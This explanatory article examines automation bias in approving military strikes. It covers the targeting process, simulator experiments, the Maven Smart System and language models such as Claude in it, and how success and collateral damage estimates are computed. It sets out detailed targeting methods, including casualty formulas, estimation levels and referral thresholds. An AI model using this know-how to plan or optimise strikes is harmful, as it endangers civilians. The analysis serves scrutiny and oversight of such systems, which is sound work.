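# Targeting dashboards and automation bias in the approval of military strikes

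## How a strike is approved and what automation bias means

Armed forces plan many air and missile strikes with decision support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. A targeting platform is a decision support system that combines intelligence, maps, target records and weapon options on one screen for planning strikes. Its users keep the authority to reject what it shows. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study how often people reject a machine's advice when it is wrong, using simulated cockpits rather than weapons. They gave the name "automation bias" to the tendency to rely too much on the machine.

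Where automation bias could enter a strike depends on who checks the target and what each person has to look at. The American military's targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes the process in detail. Procedures may have changed since then, and current editions are available online only to holders of a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs' chart of titles, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025).

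### One fixed target, from record to strike

Before anyone considers a particular target, such as a fuel depot beside an enemy airfield, the joint force commander issues guidance on which kinds of target come first and who may approve the strike list. The strike list is the set of targets that staff propose for attack in an operation.

Intelligence analysts start with a target record, a database entry listing what a site is, where it is and the evidence for both. In the United States, this record is an electronic folder of web pages and links under one identification number. Some analysts work at the commander's headquarters and others at national agencies, such as the one that interprets satellite imagery. They are closest to the raw evidence (pictures, intercepted signals and reports from informants).

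In target development, analysts turn the record into a case for attack. They work out what the depot does for the enemy, how fast the enemy could repair or replace it, and which part of it a weapon should hit. Two checks can follow. In the first, called vetting, intelligence agencies judge whether the record describes the site's function correctly. Vetting is optional, and an agency's doubts do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring vetting for every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. In the second check, called validation, a board normally compares the candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire). Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but it protects a school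 only if somebody has recognised the school and entered it.

Specialists called weaponeers then match weapons to the depot. They enter its size, shape and hardness, along with delivery conditions such as altitude and angle of fall, to calculate a success estimate, the probability that a given weapon will do the wanted damage. For each weapon under consideration, trained and certified staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, the calculated harm to civilians and civilian objects. Both estimates rest on the assumption that the building is a depot, so a 90% success estimate is not evidence that it is one.

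A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of target and forces. Among other things, the lawyer considers proportionality, which means whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The lawyer relies largely on what analysts and weaponeers have recorded for the facts.

Staff condense the depot's folder into a brief for the approver, the commander or officer with authority to order the strike. The folder holds the case for the target, the weapon calculations, the collateral damage estimate and an estimate of the chance that the weapon arrives at all. Planners normally present a summary of the whole plan, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.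 The person with the most authority therefore usually sees the shortest version of the evidence. This was also true before software, because a commander with hundreds of targets needed summaries on paper too. An error in the original record can pass through much of the process before anyone has both the time and the material to notice it.

After approval, the units that will attack receive orders and plan the mission. They can consult the detailed target information, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. A pilot overhead may see the site, unlike a crew that launches a missile at coordinates from far away. After the strike, analysts assess the physical and functional damage, the weapon's performance, the harm to civilians and whether another attack is needed. Even then, they may not notice that the target was misidentified, because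 a collapsed roof looks much the same whether or not there was fuel under it.

Newer software has not much changed the sequence of people involved in a strike. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a report on an American strike of February 2026, officials list analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. They place Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. A further review by specialists in civilian harm had become routine in recent years, though no rule required it.

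### Planned strikes and sudden ones

The depot does not move, so staff can work on it for days before an attack, or longer if a command already keeps a folder on it for a contingency plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this deliberate targeting. The sample agenda for their coordinating board covers guidance for the next 72 hours.

A missile launcher that appears on a road at noon calls for dynamic targeting, which is normally used for operations in the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step includes most of the work that took days for the depot: validation, choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate, the check against legal restrictions and approval. If nobody expected the launcher, it won't be on any list of developed targets. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of target, but they accept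 that staff may describe a sudden target in less detail before the attack. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, they allow for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For the most urgent targets, they want commanders to settle as much as possible in advance so that the officer on the scene can act on known priorities. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which contains the detailed American procedures, has restricted distribution.

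Planned targets can also come under time pressure. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 attack on Iran, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for such an assault had left less time to finalise targets.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes people who let the machine's recommendation replace their own search for information, in severe cases even against contrary evidence. The bias leads to two kinds of error by reviewers, meaning anyone who checks a proposed target before the strike, such as an analyst or a lawyer. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the platform proposes a depot, and the reviewer passes it even though a photograph in the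 folder shows a market. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the evidence in the record is eight years old, but the reviewer assumes there is no problem because no warning appears.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. It can also kill people, for instance if a reviewer overrides a correct warning that a site is a clinic. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without the bias isn't necessarily averse. That person may have calibrated trust, which means their reliance on the machine rises and falls with its accuracy.

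More accurate software may not reduce automation bias. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people stop checking a machine's recommendations after seeing it be right hundreds of times. The total number of mistakes may still fall, because a more accurate aid offers fewer wrong recommendations to accept.

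Following a wrong recommendation is not always a sign of automation bias. If a machine is right 99 times in 100 and the reviewer has no other evidence, following it is reasonable. To demonstrate the bias, an experimenter has to make better evidence available and see whether people use it.

### The founding experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simulated flight task to study automation bias. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to give a longer account of the same experiment, and its averages match the published error rates.

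Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and, on six others, gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

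| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but the students on average estimated both figures at about 82%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. Skitka found more errors among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, but a correlation among about 40 people is weak evidence that this feeling caused the errors.

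The last row of the table shows that the aided students gave more correct responses than the unaided ones over all 100 events. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but by the NASA report's tally that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Subtraction gives about 5.6 correct responses out of 12 on those events with the aid, and about 11.8 without it. A military that judged a targeting platform by its average results could therefore conclude, correctly, that the platform improved average performance, while its reviewers had become much worse at stopping the rare wrong target.

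Researchers have tested professionals as well as students working for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a magazine report on the research, describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In Skitka's second experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

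The exact rates should not be applied to strike approval. In the simulator, the trustworthy gauge was on the same screen as the bad advice. For someone reviewing a target, the contrary evidence may be in another database or may not exist. But the students had only seconds for each event and little at stake, so a lawyer who can spend an afternoon on one depot might do far better.

### How many wrong targets get through

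A little arithmetic shows why the quality of review matters so much when the lists are long. Suppose that staff propose N targets, that a share e of them is wrong, and that reviewers have a catch rate d, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. The number of wrong targets that pass is then

N × e × (1 − d).

With 1,000 targets, 5% of them wrong and a catch rate of 60%, reviewers stop 30 of the 50 wrong targets and 20 pass. The figures are invented, but they show what happens when checking gets worse or better:

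| Catch rate | Wrong targets stopped | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 0% | 0 | 50 |

The terms can also change together. If faster software doubles the list to 2,000 targets and the extra load cuts the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the number of wrong targets that pass rises from 20 to 70. If better software cuts the share of wrong targets from 5% to 2%, but reviewers stop checking because they trust the software, 20 wrong targets pass on a list of 1,000, the same number as before the improvement.

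More layers of review help to the extent that they are independent. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of the errors on their own evidence would let 8 of the 50 through. If the second reviewer works from the same faulty record, or assumes the first has checked it, the number that get through stays closer to 20.

A high approval rate alone does not show that officers are deferring to the software. In this example, 95% of the 1,000 proposed targets are correct, so perfect reviewers would approve 95% of the list. A team that approves 97% has rejected 30 targets. If all 30 were wrong, the team has approved 20 wrong targets, but if all 30 were correct, it has approved all 50 wrong ones. A commander at the end of the chain may also approve nearly everything because analysts and lawyers have already removed the bad proposals.

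Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Skitka and her colleagues knew because they had planted the errors themselves. In a war, that knowledge tends to come after the strike, and often only for the targets that journalists or investigators have reason to examine. Even a low catch rate would not show whether the reviewers had deferred to the machine or had never had the evidence to correct it.

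## Maven Smart System: what operators see and how a target moves to approval

A reviewer using a targeting platform can correct a wrong target only with evidence that is on the screen or a few clicks away. Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, so outsiders know it from demonstrations, interviews, press reports and some company documents.

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to military users, at first to search drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so some of it is the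 vendor's description of its own product.

### The map

Users work on a single map that combines drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places. In 2024, the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

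In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes what operators see as "Google Earth for war". White dots on the map show a location's elevation and coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. A label such as "fuel depot" is a conclusion that an analyst or program has already reached, and a reviewer has to open the underlying evidence to check it. CSIS reports that users can move easily between types of sensor without leaving the platform, so a reviewer with a doubt might call up a recent satellite image faster than before. The public descriptions do not mention whether a dot displays the age of its information.

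Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video and mark each potential target with a yellow box rather than a dot. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. That account is second-hand, and the display may have changed since. If it is right, the outlines have the same gap as the no-strike list, and a reviewer who took the absence of a blue outline as clearance would make an omission error.

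### From a yellow box to an order

In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detection as a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through sensor feeds.

This makes it look as if one person at one desk could do everything. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the people involved more fully. It draws on interviews with members of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and on observation of one exercise in June 2023. In the version used there, the software passes a request from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, up the chain of command for approval, on to the firing unit, and back to analysts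 who examine the damage.

Together, the two accounts give the following sequence of human actions.

| Step | What a person does | What public accounts place on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Confirms or corrects the model's label | The image or video, with a yellow box |
| Selection | Chooses the object as a target | The map, with location and surrounding forces |
| Weapon choice | Picks one of the ranked assets | Time to strike, distance, fuel |
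| Approval | Approves or refuses the request | A digital request; its contents are not public |
| Order | Sends the task to the unit | The chosen target and asset |
| Damage | Assesses the result | Sensor feeds of the site and stored damage reports |

The software finds, ranks and passes along possible targets, and a person acts at each step in the table. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). But a click records only that someone decided, so an analyst who spent ten minutes comparing the yellow box with older images leaves the same record as one who glanced at it. Checking the label matters because in military tests the models identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

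The three numbers beside each weapon option show how soon the aircraft can arrive, how far it must fly and whether it has enough fuel. An officer could carefully compare five options without reconsidering whether the truck in the box is a missile launcher.

CSIS, Probasco and the press descriptions of Maven's map do not mention a success estimate or a collateral damage estimate on its screen. CSIS does write that decision-makers need to see where civilian populations are and that the platform brings this information into the same interface. But the location of civilians is only one input to a collateral damage estimate, which also requires a weapon, an aim point and an assumption about who is inside the building. American doctrine calls for both estimates, so staff should produce them somewhere, but it is not public whether the approver reads them on Maven, in another program or on a briefing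 slide.

The approver's screen may also differ from the one in the demonstrations. Probasco reports that Maven can restrict data and change the interface based on a user's role and clearance, so a screenshot from an artillery cell is weak evidence of what a senior commander sees.

Less is public about fixed sites, for which the targeting process starts from a target record rather than live video. Palantir's documents list "target management" and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the platform's functions, and Defense One describes Maven cross-referencing military databases with open sources to propose targets. But the demonstrations mostly show the yellow-box case, in which the user already has a fresh image, and reveal little about how the screen would present an eight-year-old record containing an error.

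### What language models add

Computer vision marks objects in pictures. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, let users ask the platform questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, such as trucks that gather at the same site every week.

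Palantir supplies these functions through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool works on documents that users upload, another provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which CSIS notes illustrated planned features, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward from the same window. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes something closer to current practice, in which drone detections flow into an assistant that recommends next steps.

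Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes it as an add-on that helps synchronise other modules and does not directly recommend targets. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report by TVN24, cites the BBC's sources, who describe a larger role. They said that data from satellite and drone imagery went to Claude and other models, which helped identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Both accounts could describe the same practice. If an analyst asks Claude which of 300 detections look like missile launchers, the answer shapes the shortlist even if nobody calls it a recommendation.

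A reviewer can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it. A sentence saying that activity at a site fits a pattern of weapons transfers is harder to check, because it may be based on thousands of detections. The reviewer has to open a sample of them or accept the sentence without checking it.

The one-page report probably matters most for approval. Commanders already worked from summaries, and an analyst who shortens a folder by hand can leave out a colleague's doubt. A model can also leave out that doubt, and the page will read just as smoothly. The public accounts don't compare how often analysts and models do this.

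### Replacing Claude

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude then provided Maven's language functions. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the company's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

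It is unclear when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". In early October, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's article, which also appears on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, includes the department's statement that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Both Michael and the BBC's sources could be right if the late use took place outside Maven, but several of those sources described Claude as embedded in Maven.

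Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since said that Claude's successors are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that an institution can run on its own machines. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* covers his interview with CBS. In favor of the new models, Michael says that Maven's users like recent versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. These reports of preference and speed don't show which model makes fewer mistakes about targets. Analysts also need experience with a model to judge how far to trust it, so one who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong may have to start again with a model that makes different errors.

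Maven looks permanent. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, an acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter about Palantir. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven is also spreading into supply, readiness and budgeting.

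### The scale, and what the numbers count

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The platform is expanding into logistics and budgeting, so many of these users may never work on targeting, and the total is a poor guide to how many people review strikes.

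According to Probasco's study of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people and matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The Corps did this in training, against practice targets. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not include the rate of wrong targets for either cell. It has been widely repeated, and some later accounts leave out this context. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, for example, applies the reduction in staff to the war in Iran.

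The first day's total in that war was more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson is more cautious. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she points out that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A larger force with a longer list prepared in advance could also strike more. By day 38 the total had reached 13,000, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. That leaves roughly 12,000 for the other 37 days, or about 320 a day.

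Manson is also the source of the claim in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven can "process" from around 1,000 to 5,000 a day. "Process" could mean anything from listing a candidate to preparing a complete strike. The forces attacking Iran hit far fewer than 5,000 targets a day, so the figure can't be a count of strikes. An unnamed official in Manson's book claims that language models made targeting five times as fast. Since the ratio is the same, this is probably the same claim in another form and should not count as independent confirmation.

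None of these figures gives the time that a reviewer had for each target. The average depends on how many people reviewed the list and for how long:

hours per target = reviewers × hours each reviewer worked ÷ targets reviewed.

Suppose 40 reviewers each work ten hours a day on a list of 1,000 targets. Each target gets 24 minutes of review if they do all the work on the day of the attack, and 12 hours if they spread it over the 30 working days before. The number of strikes on the day is the same in both cases. A real calculation would also have to include time spent on rejected proposals, which don't appear in a strike total. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all review the same target, they split the time for that target. The average could also hide a hurried decision on a difficult site in a list of easy ones.

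Some of the work on the 1,000 targets for the first day against Iran must have come earlier, but there is no public figure for how many had a recent review. The daily total was lower later in the campaign, but staff may also have been working through targets that had appeared only that week.

Sankar, whose company sells the software, gave CBS a figure that comes closer to measuring human time. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to 14.4 seconds. The figure covers only planning, and lawyers and commanders may spend much longer. But nobody can reread the evidence for a target in 14 seconds, so if Sankar is right, any real check has to happen before or after planning.

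When Probasco wrote, Army leaders hoped that firing units would work even faster, making 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions equally and worked separately, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

CSIS claims that Maven can "speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but later came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them.

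Her account concerns one person, and the GZERO Media summary does not specify how many targets he accepted, how many were wrong, or whether he was in an exercise. If nearly all were correct and he could see that in the pictures, clicking fast would have been reasonable. The story fits the laboratory pattern in which people check less after a run of correct recommendations. It shows that an initially sceptical soldier can come to check less too, but not how often this happens among 100,000 users.

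CSIS has less direct evidence on this point than its wording suggests. It bases the conclusion on the interface, which allows "human validation" of the labels that AI models produce. The ability to reject a label does not show how often operators reject wrong ones, and CSIS gives no figure for this. The productivity figures it cites measure speed and staffing.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, makes a better argument for the same conclusion. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If software does the assembling, people could analyse each target more carefully and still work faster. Probasco found one instance of users paying this kind of attention, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed and worked with the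 developers to improve it.

Whether the freed time goes into checking depends on how many more targets staff take on. If a target used to take 100 hours of work, three of them for analysis, the same staff handling ten times as many targets would have ten hours for each. If the software did all the assembling, the time for analysis could more than triple. CSIS reports a tenfold gain in speed from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. If those gains multiply and commanders use all of the increase to produce more targets, each target gets two hours, less than the three analysts had before. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, so only the direction of this calculation deserves much weight. It suggests that CSIS could be right if the pace increases moderately but wrong if it increases greatly.

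Former officials believe that commanders have mostly chosen to pursue more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the main purpose of these systems at present is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Results from combat do not yet support the claim that faster targeting is no less rigorous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Project Maven's software reduced harm in Somalia. Bloomberg reported that staff relied too heavily on Maven before the strike on a school in Minab, though Palantir disputes this. Manson's account of the targeter is a reason to test the claim about rigour with planted errors, as Skitka and her colleagues did in the simulator.

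### NATO's version and Ukraine's Delta

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. In an alliance, the country that collected the intelligence on a target may not release all of it to the officer approving the strike. Maven can limit what each user sees by clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. It also has a portal for requests to disclose American intelligence to partners. An allied officer could therefore see a target on the shared map without the intercepted call or informant's report that put it there, and would have to rely on the judgment of whoever had seen that intelligence. How often that happens on NATO's version is not public.

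Ukraine's forces use Delta, a domestic system that also gathers reports and video on a shared map. A commander with live drone video of a tank can check the label directly, but has to trust the reporter when a marker is based on someone else's report. It is unclear how much of the evidence behind such a marker a Ukrainian approver can open before ordering a strike.

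## Success estimates and collateral damage estimates: how the numbers are made

Before a planned strike reaches the approver, staff normally attach a success estimate for the weapon and a collateral damage estimate for nearby civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a restricted instruction that later became public, gives the fullest public description of how American staff estimate civilian harm. Its replacement is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, so some details may have changed. The method's weapon tables are stored on a secret military network, and the figures in the following examples are invented.

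### Coordinates and their error

Both estimates start from coordinates, which always carry some error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff express target location error as a radius. If it is 8 metres, the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded coordinates 90% of the time. Weapons also miss their aim points, so there is a delivery error too, the radius within which 90% of munitions should land. Staff combine them as follows:

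total error = √(location error² + delivery error²).

A location error of 8 metres and a delivery error of 6 metres give a total error of 10 metres. Better guidance reduces only the delivery error, so a weapon that always hit its aim point would still have a total error of 8 metres.

A small location error means only that the bomb should land on the building in the target record, whatever that building really is.

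### From accuracy to a success estimate

In principle, a success estimate is the chance that the weapon lands close enough, multiplied by the chance that a weapon landing there does the wanted damage. If misses scatter in a bell-shaped pattern that is the same in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance r is

1 − 0.1^((r ÷ total error)²).

A weapon with a total error of 10 metres has a 90% chance of landing within 10 metres of its target. That is close enough if the target is a fuel tank that a blast at that distance would wreck. If the target is a buried bunker that needs a hit within 5 metres, the chance falls to 44%. The estimate also depends on what the planner counts as success, because closing a bridge for a day takes less damage than collapsing its span.

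Suppose a weapon has a 0.9 chance of hitting close enough to the fuel tank, and such a hit has a 0.89 chance of destroying it. Multiplying these gives a success estimate of about 0.8. American target folders contain a separate estimate of whether the weapon arrives at all, so the 0.8 may not account for the chance that the enemy shoots the missile down.

With two such weapons, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

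1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

This holds only if the weapons fail independently. Two bombs aimed at the same coordinates share any location error. If one time in ten the coordinates are so far off that neither bomb can work, each bomb can still have a success estimate of 0.8, but the chance for the pair drops to about 0.89.

An error in the target record makes a bigger difference. Suppose there is only a 0.7 chance that the record identifies the site correctly. Even if the strike has the full 0.96 chance of destroying the site, the chance that it destroys a real military target is 0.7 × 0.96, or about 0.67.

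| Weapons | Success estimate | Chance of destroying a real military target | Chance of destroying something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Adding weapons cannot raise the chance of destroying a real military target above 0.7, and each added weapon makes the strike more likely to destroy a building wrongly recorded as a military target. Rechecking the evidence could help more. If new imagery supports the record and raises the chance that it is correct from 0.7 to 0.95, two weapons have a 0.91 chance of destroying a real target. If the imagery contradicts the record, staff can drop the target.

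The approver may never see a figure like the 0.7. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on estimating collateral damage treats positive identification of the target as a yes-or-no condition. The analysis stops if the condition isn't met, and otherwise goes ahead as though no doubt remained. Yet a footnote in the same instruction reports that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The specialist who calculates civilian harm only confirms that somebody else has identified the target. A vision model's confidence score may not be a reliable substitute for the probability that the identification is correct, because such scores can be poorly calibrated.

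### Five levels of analysis

The collateral damage method gives each warhead a hazard distance that includes the total error. Analysts draw a circle of this radius around the aim point on an image, or extend the outline of the target by the same distance, and look for civilians and protected objects inside. If they find none, they report "low" and stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next level, where the distance is usually smaller because the rules on the weapon are tighter.

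| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within range of any conventional weapon? | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within range of guided weapons as a class? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within range of this warhead and fuze? | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Would bursting the warhead underground or inside the target protect nearby buildings? | That warhead, usually with a delay fuze |
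| 5 | How many civilian casualties should the commander expect? | An attack with the analysed weapon, sometimes only by day or only by night |

The process can improve a plan before anyone estimates casualties. If a house is too close to the target for a bomb that bursts on the surface, the analyst and the weaponeer can look for a smaller warhead or one that explodes underground. But these restrictions can make the mission more likely to fail or put the aircrew at greater risk.

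A strike with a "low" collateral damage estimate can still hurt people outside the target. At the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the edge of the radius where a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the threshold is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from the blast. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces have seen it injure civilians in operations.

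Analysts can work through the levels by hand or with software. According to a 2019 Air Force document, the armed forces had made one program, DCiDE, mandatory for this work. US Central Command told Defense Daily that such programs need direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon says a newer program, which incorporates DCiDE, has automated more of the process. An approver who distrusts the final figure would therefore have to question both the calculation and what the analyst typed in.

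### Counting the people

At level 5, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula for each affected building or area:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The number of people comes from a table of densities for places such as homes, schools and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events. Analysts can replace these figures with local observations. The casualty factor is the share of those people whom staff expect the strike to kill or injure.

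In a simplified example, an area holds 20 people and the casualty factor is 0.3, which gives 6 expected casualties. With 60 people there, the estimate is 18. If the threshold for referring the decision to a higher commander is 10, only the second estimate exceeds it, although the bomb and the coordinates are the same. An old census or a family that has taken in relatives could account for the difference in headcount.

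The American method allows only two casualty factors, 1.0 and 0.25. For people indoors, analysts use 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half touches it. With 20 people in the affected area, the casualty estimate is 20 with the higher factor and 5 with the lower. Moving the aim point by a metre could therefore take the estimate across a threshold of 10, even if the location error is several metres.

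Some of the method's simplifications exaggerate the harm, because the Joint Chiefs round hazard distances up and use maximum population densities for each activity. But a density table can't show who is in a particular building at the time of a strike. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures, which he is sure were very old. Israel's forces in Gaza have also relied on estimates of how many people remained in a building.

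### The casualty threshold

The 2015 method compares the casualty estimate with a "cutoff value" in the rules of engagement. If the estimates for day, night and special events all exceed the cutoff, the result is "high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. If any of the three estimates is at or below the cutoff, the result is "low", with a restriction such as "night attack only". With a cutoff of 30, a strike that staff expect to kill or injure 29 civilians would count as "low".

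After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to cause 30 or more civilian casualties needed authorisation from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush, according to WBUR (2016). For most targets during much of the Obama administration, the threshold was zero.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily where these numbers came from. He said that on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. According to Gersten, Central Command then held a conference to set numbers in advance, partly so that a commander could overrule such objections and approve a strike that fell below the limit.

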